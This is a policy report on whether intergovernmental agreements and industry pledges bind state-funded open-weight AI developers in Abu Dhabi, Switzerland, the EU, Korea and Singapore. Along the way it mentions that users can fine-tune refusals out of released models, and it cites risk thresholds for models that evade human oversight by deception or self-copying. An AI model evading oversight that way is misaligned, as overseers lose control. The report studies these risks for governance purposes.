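# Reaching state-funded open model developers through agreements between governments

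## State-funded developers of open models and what it means to reach them

A large language model is a program that generates text from other text using a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers and takes a great deal of computing power, and whoever has them can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Other developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and several of these developers belong to governments or are publicly funded: a research institute and a university in Abu Dhabi, two federal universities in Switzerland, a consortium with an EU grant, and a national programme in Singapore. South Korea's government runs a competition among companies with similar aims.

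People who worry about AI being misused, for instance in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, want developers to test models before release and withhold any that prove dangerous. They have mostly worked with commercial developers through voluntary pledges and industry forums. A state-funded developer, meaning one that a state owns, controls or mainly pays for, can also be reached through its government, which signs declarations and technology deals with other governments. The question is which route produces commitments that still hold when a developer is ready to release a model.

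### Open-weight and fully open release

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data, code and methods. Most releases called "open" include only the weights, as MBZUAI (2026), the university in Abu Dhabi, said when it launched its fully open K2 Horizon models in September 2026.

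The distinction between open-source and open-weight models is not always clear. In November MBZUAI released PAN 2, a model that predicts the results of an action as video, along with its weights and training code. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) mentions no training data, and without that data PAN 2 is only open-weight. The European consortium OpenEuroLLM published the data for the main phase of training its model Prelude 9B, but the data for the last phase was still in preparation, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026).

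Full openness can both help and harm safety. Outsiders can search the training data for material that should not be there, or compare copies of the model saved at different stages of training to see when a behaviour appeared. But anyone with enough computing power can also use the same recipe to rebuild the model without its filters.

No developer can take back either kind of release. The weights are files that people run on their own machines, so the developer cannot see how they use them, shut out a user or force a correction on copies already in circulation. Deleting the files from Hugging Face, the website where most developers post them, does not affect those copies. The law is little help either, because MBZUAI and OpenEuroLLM publish under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that grants its copyright permissions irrevocably. Users can also remove the developer's built-in refusals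 through further training, at a small fraction of the original training cost. The Swiss model Apertus had passed four million downloads a year after its launch, as Ibrahim reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), and the makers of Singapore's SEA-LION had already adapted it for their own purposes.

LG AI Research, one of the Korean competitors, published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0, but with about 750 billion parameters the model needs several high-end processors, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, a Korean news report. LG therefore offered the successor, K-EXAONE 2.5, through an API, a connection to its own servers for which each user needs a key. LG can cancel a key, but it can do nothing about downloaded copies of 2.0. The hardware requirement keeps hobbyists from running those copies, but not anyone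 who can rent the processors. A safety commitment for an open model therefore has to achieve its purpose before the developer uploads the weights.

### The developers

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body, and has published the Falcon models since 2023. The largest, Falcon 180B, came out that year and has 180 billion parameters. TII's 2026 releases are small. The reasoning model Falcon H1R 7B has 7 billion parameters, as does Falcon-Emirati, a model of the local dialect. Gulf News reported in *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* that TII launched Falcon-Emirati in October with a speech recogniser of 1.6 billion parameters. Hakim Hacid, TII's chief researcher for AI, presents the small sizes as a choice. In WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national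 AI capabilities* (2026), he pointed to Falcon as evidence that advanced models do not need vast computing resources.

Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) opened in Abu Dhabi in 2020. Its Institute of Foundation Models, founded in May 2025, has staff in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. MBZUAI's K2 Horizon consists of six models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters. The largest model uses 23 billion of its parameters at a time. MBZUAI calls K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in AI history.

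G42 is an Abu Dhabi company whose investors include Microsoft and Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign funds. It is also the main Emirati recipient of licensed US chips. Its subsidiary Inception made the first Jais models for Arabic with MBZUAI in 2023. In October 2026, MBZUAI and a company named Inception42 introduced Jais 3, a set of six open language models with up to 375 billion parameters. WAM's *MBZUAI, Inception42 launch Jais 3 Arabic AI models* (2026) traces all six to K2 Horizon.

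The Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between the federal universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre CSCS, developed Apertus. The models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and are fully open. A successor, Apertus 2.0, is in training in Lugano and due in 2027; Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said it would be the largest model CSCS can train on its own machines, as Blick reported in *Apertus 2.0*.

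OpenEuroLLM builds models for European languages with money from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. It announced its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026, after training it on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. Prelude has about 9 billion parameters and received no safety training. In its announcement, *Prelude 9B*, OpenEuroLLM said that the model has no refusal behaviour and warned against deploying it as a chatbot without further work.

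Since June 2025, companies in Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project have competed in elimination rounds for government-owned processors and other support. SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage remain, and the science ministry will choose two of them in February 2027. Their models are the largest in this group. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters (The Korea Times, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, 2026), and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion. The government also plans a separate frontier programme of 4.7 trillion won from March 2027, which has made the first project's future uncertain (Lee, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026).

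AI Singapore, a national programme funded by the country's National Research Foundation and hosted by the National University of Singapore, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The programme now mostly adapts other developers' open models. For example, a 27-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION from 2025 is based on Google's Gemma 3.

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, and these developers' models trail the strongest closed ones. Korea aimed for about 95 percent of the performance of the world's top systems. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion* reports that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, has since conceded that the gap widened after Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April 2026. On LG's own tests, K-EXAONE 2.5 roughly matches DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a lighter Chinese model. The case for commitments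 therefore rests mainly on the models these developers will publish next, and several have larger or stronger ones under way.

### Three ties to the state

A government can give orders to a government body. TII is a clear example, since the secretary-general of its parent council, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the UAE's president on advanced technology. If the government decides that TII should run a certain test before publishing, it can order the test without needing a contract or going to court.

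Grantees are further from government. A university or consortium takes public money, often for a defined project, and by academic custom decides for itself what to publish. The state can influence it through the conditions of the grant and the prospect of another. Apertus, OpenEuroLLM and SEA-LION belong in this group, and MBZUAI can be tentatively included. MBZUAI is a university, but it describes K2 Horizon as the work of "national institutions" and its own research as a commitment to the UAE's national AI strategy. It is probably closer to its government than ETH Zurich is to Switzerland's.

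States are tied to companies through shares or contracts. G42 has state-linked investors, and the Korean teams are in a contest from which the state can eliminate them. In August 2026 the ministry dropped the startup Motif Technologies despite its strong results on global benchmarks, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. LG and SK Telecom are large private firms with plenty of other money, and strictly speaking the state funds their entries rather than the firms themselves. They matter here because their entries are sovereign models, which a state sponsors to depend less on foreign suppliers.

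A single release can involve more than one of these ties, so a promise from one partner may not bind the others. Jais 3 has a university and a company behind it, and OpenEuroLLM's partners answer to employers in several countries.

### What moves the developers, and why states pay

Commercial laboratories' revenue depends on customers who may leave and investors who dislike scandals and lawsuits. Much of the pressure behind voluntary safety pledges works through this dependence. A developer that gives its models away and gets its budget from a ministry faces little of that pressure. Apertus 1.5 is not a commercial product, as Ibrahim noted. Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* contrasts TII, an applied research institute, with laboratories that focus on commercial deployment.

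This is an inference from the developers' funding sources, and it fits some of them better than others. Inception42 markets Jais 3 to businesses, MBZUAI offers K2 Horizon through Amazon's cloud as well as by download, and LG is using free access to attract developers. TII runs a joint laboratory with Nvidia, which it presumably wants to keep. Still, for the public institutes and universities, the people worth persuading are ministers, funders and fellow researchers, and what persuades them depends on why the state wanted a model.

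Language is the reason they give most readily. Al Bannai said of Falcon-Emirati that "our language belongs in the future we are building", and OpenEuroLLM lists linguistic and cultural diversity among its three aims. The motive has limits in practice, since about 80 percent of Prelude's training data is English, mathematics and code.

Independence probably matters more. Schlag told an audience in Zurich that Switzerland has no guarantee of access to foreign AI. Blick cited as the prominent example Anthropic's blocking of Claude in June 2026 because of US export controls. The Korean project is meant to reduce reliance on foreign systems, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). The UAE wants its economy to depend less on oil and gas, and Combs, in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, describes the country's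 AI spending as part of that effort.

State-funded model development is also about national standing. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, describes the UAE as "not just a consumer of frontier technologies". When critics called the Korean contest a failure, Ryu answered that it had helped a Korean model reach third place in a global ranking.

Not all of these motives require publication. A ministry that fears losing access to a foreign model needs weights on its own machines, but it does not need to publish them. A dialect model can serve its speakers through a website; TII, for example, announced Falcon-Emirati for its own Falcon Chat platform. Publication mainly brings prestige, along with free testing by outsiders and a community of users who build on the model. It also lets smaller programmes such as SEA-LION start from someone else's work. If that is right, a government that agrees to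 delay or withhold a dangerous release gives up some prestige and goodwill but keeps most of its independence. That makes such an agreement more plausible than talk of sovereignty suggests, though a state that has promoted its programme on being first and most open may not see that loss as small.

### Four tests for "reached"

A government's signature or a company's pledge may not affect the developer's next model release. From here on, a channel "reaches" a developer if the resulting promise passes four tests.

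1. **The developer is covered.** The promise has to bind whoever decides to publish. A minister's signature may bind the ministry and leave a university free, while a company pledge binds only the companies that sign it. The Emirati case shows why one has to look at names: at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 the UAE signed a ministers' statement, and TII separately signed the pledge for developers.

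2. **The promise says something specific about release.** A general undertaking to develop AI safely does not tell a laboratory whether to upload a model on Thursday. A specific one names a test to run first, a result that would stop publication, or a period in which outsiders may examine the model. It also has to address open weights as such, since a plan to monitor users or withdraw a faulty version presupposes control that the developer gives up on publication.

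3. **Someone can check it.** Fully open developers do better than most here, because outsiders can inspect data and code that other laboratories keep secret. But they can do so only after the release, when the finding comes too late to stop anything. A check that counts needs access beforehand, or at least a published record of which tests the developer ran and what they showed.

4. **Breaking it costs something.** The cost may be money, processors, a chip licence or standing among other states; it need not be a legal penalty. It does have to attach to the promise. Korea's ministry can suspend support for its teams, but the clause that Ryu cited concerns the state of the government's budget, so a team that published a dangerous model would not lose its processors under that clause.

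## What governments promised at Seoul and what followed

Governments held the first summit on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced three government texts. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and its annex, a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains all three texts.

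### Who signed

The leaders came from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU. All 11 also signed the Ministerial Statement, as did 17 other countries. Those 17 included the UAE, Switzerland, India and Saudi Arabia, which signed neither of the other two texts.

China took part in the Seoul summit in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but signed nothing. It did not join the ministers' agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

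The governments behind Falcon, K2 and Apertus therefore never joined the leaders' text on safety science, while those behind SEA-LION, the Korean models and OpenEuroLLM agreed to all three texts.

### What the leaders agreed

The Seoul Declaration states the leaders' positions with the verbs "affirm", "recognize", "support", "call for" and "advocate". In the one paragraph that addresses developers, the leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI and took note of the pledge companies made at the same summit. They also said they would keep supporting the voluntary code of conduct for developers that the G7 had drafted through its Hiroshima Process. The Declaration does not discuss risk thresholds or open models, though it uses the phrase "publicly available AI systems" in a sentence about environmental sustainability.

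The Statement of Intent is more practical. The leaders expressed a "shared intent" to bring their technical methods closer together, which "may include", among other steps, sharing information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate", monitoring safety incidents, and creating evaluations together. They also stated an ambition to build an international network. The leaders had public research and testing bodies in mind and asked nothing of developers.

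### What the ministers agreed

The Ministerial Statement matters most for state-funded developers because the UAE and Switzerland signed it and because it is the only one of the three with risk thresholds. A threshold is a level at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. The ministers said a model could pose such risks if it could give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying itself without permission.

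The ministers recognized a role for governments in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models in their jurisdictions. That wording presumably covers open-weight models, but it also covers free chatbots, and the ministers did not distinguish between the two. They also recognized an "increasing role" in promoting credible outside evaluations of potentially dangerous models developed at home. They said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit in Paris.

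The criteria that ministers suggested for assessing a model include the robustness of its safeguards and its reach. Both would fit open release well, because users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and its developer cannot limit its reach. But the ministers did not apply either criterion to open weights.

Ministers used "committed", the strongest verb in the statement, four times: for access to AI resources for small firms and universities, resources for researchers, AI education, and advancing AI technologies. They did not use it in the part on safety, where the verbs are "recognize", "acknowledge", "encourage", "plan" and "aim". The UK government used stronger language in its press release, saying that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds and had committed to work with companies on safeguards.

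### States as owners and funders

None of the three texts binds a signatory as the owner or funder of a laboratory. The ministers wrote as hosts and regulators. They looked forward to "constructive dialogue with developers" and to partnership with the private sector and academia, as if governments were never developers themselves. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, likewise gave companies the job of setting thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries the job of setting thresholds at which risks become severe. The government in Abu Dhabi would help set the thresholds for severe risk, but it also owns a developer that would have to respect the release thresholds.

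The ministers came closest to addressing state-funded developers in their paragraphs on innovation, where they recognised that governments should prioritise investment and research and "consider" legal and institutional frameworks for safe development. A signatory that pays for a model could read this as a reason to attach safety conditions to the money, or equally as a reference to privacy and copyright law, which the ministers gave as examples.

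The Ministerial Statement does poorly on the four tests from the previous section:

- **Coverage.** The UAE signed and can instruct TII, so a duty in the text would have had a short way to travel. Switzerland's signature leaves the decision to publish Apertus with its universities and their partners. The safety passages also mostly concern "frontier" models, a word that the ministers left undefined. A 7-billion-parameter Falcon model almost certainly falls outside it, and MBZUAI could argue that its largest K2 model does too.
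- **Content.** The ministers named no test to run before release and no result that would stop one. A laboratory could have published any model the following morning without contradicting its government's signature.
- **Checking.** Nobody has to report on anything. The only date in the safety passages is the Paris summit, and it belongs to an ambition.
- **Cost.** The text contains no penalty. A state could in principle lose standing by ignoring it, but it is hard to shame a government for failing to act on a role that it merely recognised.

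A ministry that wants to keep a non-binding promise can still act on it, but this one contains little that the ministry could pass on to the developers it funds. The thresholds could have supplied the missing content, so the promise's practical effect depended heavily on what happened to them.

### The thresholds at Paris and New Delhi

The deadline was the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, but attention had begun to drift before it opened. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* argued that the summits' credibility depended on keeping the core safety commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. It asked in particular for progress updates on the companies' safety frameworks, an international scientific report on AI safety, and the network of safety institutes, but did not list the governments' thresholds.

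The priorities of the Paris statement, as listed in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, did not include them either. The priorities included open, inclusive and safe AI, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, sustainability and international cooperation. A column in the Deccan Herald criticized the summit for this omission. It argued for clearer capability levels that would trigger further audits, and for turning the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements to test before release.

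The US and the UK did not sign the text from the third summit, in Paris. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries did, including China, France and India, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. The UK had hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second, in Seoul, where China signed nothing.

The next declaration, issued after the New Delhi summit of February 2026, had broad support. The official text lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Fortune (2026) had reported 88 countries and organisations when the declaration appeared. The US, the UK, China, the UAE, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea and Singapore all endorsed it, so it covers every state sponsor relevant to this subject.

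The declaration contains no thresholds, does not mention frontier models or their developers, and does not use the words "safety" or "risk". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", as well as a "voluntary and non-binding" collection of tools and benchmarks. A passage on economic growth states that open-source AI applications, "where appropriate", can help systems spread and adapt to new uses. A state-funded developer could cite the declaration in favour of publishing its next model, but the declaration gives no guidance on when to delay a release.

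The ministers' plan for shared thresholds thus seems to have lapsed without any announcement, as part of a wider change in governments' priorities. By 2025, according to Tech Policy Press, their attention had moved from safety to innovation, sovereignty and technological competition. Sovereignty is also the main reason states fund their own models, so the shift that weakened the safety texts helped the programmes those texts might have applied to.

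### The network of safety institutes

The leaders' goal of a network of AI safety institutes fared better. These institutes are public bodies that study and test AI models, and several governments had founded one by the time of the Seoul summit. Governments launched the network in November 2024, six months after the Statement of Intent. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya had signed only the Ministerial Statement, so countries outside the leaders' group can join. The UAE, Switzerland, India and Saudi Arabia have not joined.

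| | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | Seoul Ministerial Statement | New Delhi Declaration | Member of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | no | yes | yes | no |
| Switzerland | no | yes | yes | no |
| EU | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| South Korea | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Singapore | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| India | no | yes | yes | no |
| Saudi Arabia | no | yes | yes | no |
| China | no | no | yes | no |

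In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member is CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for rigorous measurement.

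The work since then has been technical. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, as described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, written for outside evaluators, covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities, and keep records. An institute in Abu Dhabi or Lausanne could use it now without joining the network. But the guidance covers only how to test a model, and leaves open what should follow from the result.

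The members have also tested models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's three published joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of several languages and of cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025, in which the US did not take part. The paper found no later exercises.

None of these exercises appears to have involved a state-funded open model. For the multilingual test, Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Both models came from companies and were already available for download. In the agent test, the members mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026)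 says model capabilities were "not the primary focus". Even if the members had used a Falcon model in one of these exercises, their findings would have come after its release, so the exercise would not have been a check in the sense of the third test.

Joining would not automatically give the UAE or Switzerland much say either. Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in each exercise and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so money alone does not explain the pattern. The documents do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

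Automated scoring in the agent test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This matters for state-funded models because many of their developers build for languages that commercial developers serve badly, and the network's tools may be weakest in those languages. New members such as the UAE could help improve the tools for Arabic, which would be a better reason to invite them than the symbolic value of a longer membership list.

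South Korea, Singapore and the EU, by contrast, each belong to the network and also fund open models. Their institutes could examine A.X K2's successor or the next SEA-LION before release without a treaty, through an arrangement between two public bodies in the same country. But the same government would then be both funding and evaluating the model. An evaluation by another member's institute would be more credible, and the Statement of Intent offers some basis for requesting one, since it mentions sharing information about models and creating evaluations together.

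### Do governments keep their summit promises?

The best-known measurements come from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has scored governments on their summit promises since 1996. Its analysts pick a sample of commitments and search public sources for what each member did in the following year. Full compliance scores +1, partial compliance or work in progress scores 0, and failure or contrary action scores −1. The analysts average the scores across the seven countries and the EU, then convert the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0 percent, 0 as 50 percent and +1 as 100 percent.

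In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) reports average compliance of 92 percent with AI commitments since 2018, compared with 78 percent for all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together at the G7. But the average covers only four of the 57 AI commitments that leaders made between 2018 and 2024, with scores of 75, 100, 94 and 100 percent. Three of the four were about things that governments are happy to do: retraining workers, sharing research results, and rallying partners around the G7's "open and human centric approach" to AI.

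Compliance is lower in a wider sample. *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 Évian summit, puts compliance with 22 digital commitments at 74 percent, slightly below the overall average, based on the group's data. The newest scores are in the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, in which van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) assessed 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. They found average compliance of 80 percent, down from 92 percent for the 2024 summit. Two of the 20 directly concerned AI, one on its adoption by small firms and the other on its use in energy systems. Each scored 88 percent, because six of the eight members complied fully and two partly.

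These numbers are weak evidence of whether governments will keep the promises they made at Seoul. None of the 20 commitments assessed in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) concerned the safety of models, and the only one on AI was about its use at work. The UAE, Switzerland, South Korea and Singapore are not in the G7. A government can also score +1 on a promise to support something by spending money on it, but keeping a promise to hold back a model would mean giving something up.

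The ministers' statement would be hard to score, because a government that recognised its role in identifying thresholds has arguably complied without doing anything further. The companies' pledge at the same summit was easier to score because it asked for a document by a set date. A civil-society tracker cited in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) found that six firms had fully kept the pledge, four had partly kept it and six had not.

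### Words without duties, or groundwork

Sceptics think this record discredits the whole method. After Paris, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that each country, left alone, will put its own narrow interests ahead of common security, so only meaningful international agreements can help, and the time for "polite summit declarations" is over. The argument is particularly strong for open models, because a state that delays a release gives up prestige while its rivals go on publishing, and the Seoul texts contain no assurance that those rivals will wait too.

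One defense of the summits is that governments rarely begin with binding agreements. Before the Paris summit, Brookings described the Bletchley process as a possible building block for cooperation and said Seoul had given it momentum. Participants quoted by Computer Weekly around the time of the Seoul summit also valued the meetings for opening a dialogue and laying a foundation for later action, though they conceded that the work was at an early stage.

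The record since 2024 partly supports both the defenders and the sceptics of non-binding texts. The network grew out of one sentence stating an ambition, and its institutes have stayed in contact, run tests together and written down a common method even though governments lost interest in safety as a theme. The defenders predicted roughly this. But cooperation continued where it required almost nothing of governments, and it halted on thresholds, which might one day have obliged a signatory to stop a release. The sceptics seem to be right on thresholds, which matter most for a developer with a finished model.

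The contacts formed so far are also of little help in reaching the state-funded developers, because neither the UAE nor Switzerland has an institute in the network. They mostly connect governments that were already talking to one another. In the Ministerial Statement, however, both countries accepted that governments have a role in managing the risks of publicly available frontier models and in promoting outside evaluation of those developed at home. A negotiator who wants TII or MBZUAI to let outsiders test a model before publication can start from that acceptance, but would still have to propose an actual duty and offer a reason to accept it.

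## What state-funded developers have promised as signatories of industry pledges

On 21 May 2024, the day the leaders agreed to the Seoul Declaration, the British and South Korean governments also announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge by 16 AI developers. Two of the 16, TII and G42, were state-funded developers from Abu Dhabi. The pledge committed them to writing a document by a fixed date, which the ministers' statement did not do.

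### The terms of the pledge

The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, a developer has to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

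That is a specific promise about release, which the ministers never made. But each signatory sets its own thresholds, judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) quoted two early critics. Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to companies deciding both what is dangerous and what to do about it. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, saw no mention of consequences. There was already some reason for doubt. Four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let outsiders test their models before release, but three had not given the UK's safety institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

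The signatories did not directly address open-weight release. They promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", which doesn't help once a developer has decided to publish them. But they also agreed that risk assessments should consider how well safeguards hold up against foreseeable misuse. Read strictly, this requires a developer about to release its weights to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. A developer that read it more loosely could test the model with its refusals intact and claim to have complied.

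Several clauses give a role to the signatory's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. Signatories should take that government's advice on thresholds where appropriate, follow the relevant international agreements it has joined, and share with it details that they cannot publish. Microsoft's home government is an outside party, but TII's home government owns it, so TII could satisfy these clauses by talking to its own parent council. Governments never produced their shared thresholds for severe risk, so signatories have no international agreement on thresholds to follow.

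### After the signatures

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit opened. The company presented it as a set of protocols for "risk assessment, governance and external oversight" (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*). TII published nothing by the deadline.

METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tracked which companies have published safety policies. The March 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed G42 among 11 companies with a published policy and TII among the signatories without one. A later copy of the list added Nvidia to the companies with a policy but still showed TII without one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, counted 12 published policies, including G42's but none from TII. TII does not appear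 to have published a policy since, and G42 does not appear to have revised its own.

| | TII | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to the state | research arm of a government council | company with state-linked investors |
| Signed the pledge | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Safety framework | none in METR's count of December 2025 | published February 2025 |
| US partners | Amazon and Nvidia | Microsoft, as an investor |

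Like TII, several private companies missed the deadline. By METR's count, ten of the original 16 signatories have published a framework. Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI have not, while IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Four more companies joined the pledge in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), and two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, still had no framework that December. One of the two Emirati signatories has published a framework, which is close to the overall rate, so state ownership is not needed to explain why the other has not.

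### What G42 promised in its framework

G42 began with two thresholds, one biological and one cyber. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons that are much more damaging. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks in a way that causes critical damage. G42's website lists autonomous operation and manipulation as possible additions. G42 currently has no threshold for a model that evades human oversight, one of the two examples of severe risk that ministers gave at Seoul.

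According to extracts collected by METR, G42 intends to start with inexpensive tests on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. If its model does worse than another developer's model that is known to be clearly below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. If these tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 studies the model in depth. Testers try to bring out everything the model can do, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further) so that it stops refusing requests, and they may test an Arabic or Hindi model in its own language.

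The presumption would spare a small developer a lot of work, and it is reasonable as long as the benchmarks track the dangerous ability. It is less safe for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them after release. A fair comparison would include some fine-tuning, which G42 seems to reserve for the in-depth tests.

For models that reach a threshold, G42 defined four levels of protection against misuse by users and four levels of security against theft. It must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot provide the required protection against misuse, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot provide the required security. The requirement to restrict deployment is weaker than the pledge's promise not to deploy at all, although a restriction could go that far.

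The levels also seem to mean that G42 may publish a model's weights only if the model is below both thresholds, though G42 does not say so. In its summary, the lowest security level carries the note "potential for open-source release". The next level requires that a malicious person or organisation be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, which rules out publishing them. Protection against misuse at that level includes monitoring users in real time and filtering their requests, which also requires the model to stay on the developer's servers.

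G42's rule is stricter than those of some of its peers. Google DeepMind reserved the option to accept a model that has reached one of its thresholds if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Meta's rule was closer to G42's, since the framework METR extracted marked the "high" risk level "Do not release".

Outside checks are G42's weak point. Four of its own officers sit on the board that oversees the framework, and they report serious breaches to the company's executive committee. Outsiders are to review the framework's adequacy every year, but they will be assessing the text and may never see a model before its release. G42 also promised annual transparency reports, but its page on the framework links to none. It did consult METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, when writing the framework. According to Finance Middle East,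 it has also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform for testing models on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

Other companies do not set a high standard for risk governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on, among other things, whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. G42 scored 25 percent because it mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail, but the median was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. By July 2026, the frameworks of five leading US developers had become fuller but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

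It is also unclear how much of Abu Dhabi's output the framework covers. MBZUAI, which co-developed Jais 3, has not signed the pledge.

### Why G42 published and TII did not

If American leverage explains why G42 published a framework and TII did not, it more likely came from US chip licences than from investment or partnerships. G42 needed the licences, and Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in it the month before the Seoul summit, according to *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024), so it had good reason to look responsible to Americans. TII also runs a joint laboratory with Nvidia and offers several Falcon models through Amazon's cloud, but neither relationship led to a framework. A company that hosts a model may have less influence than one that owns part of the developer, but Microsoft had also invested in Inflection and Mistral, and neither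 published a framework.

G42's security levels partly fit this account. The higher ones are meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing weights, which would reassure an official licensing chip exports to the Gulf. But 11 of the 12 frameworks in METR's collection include measures against theft, and the pledge called for such measures. The licence terms would be better evidence.

TII may instead have thought that it had nothing to report under the pledge because it had no frontier models. The pledge covers only frontier models, defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". TII's largest model in February 2025, Falcon 180B, was already more than a year old, and its 2026 releases are much smaller.

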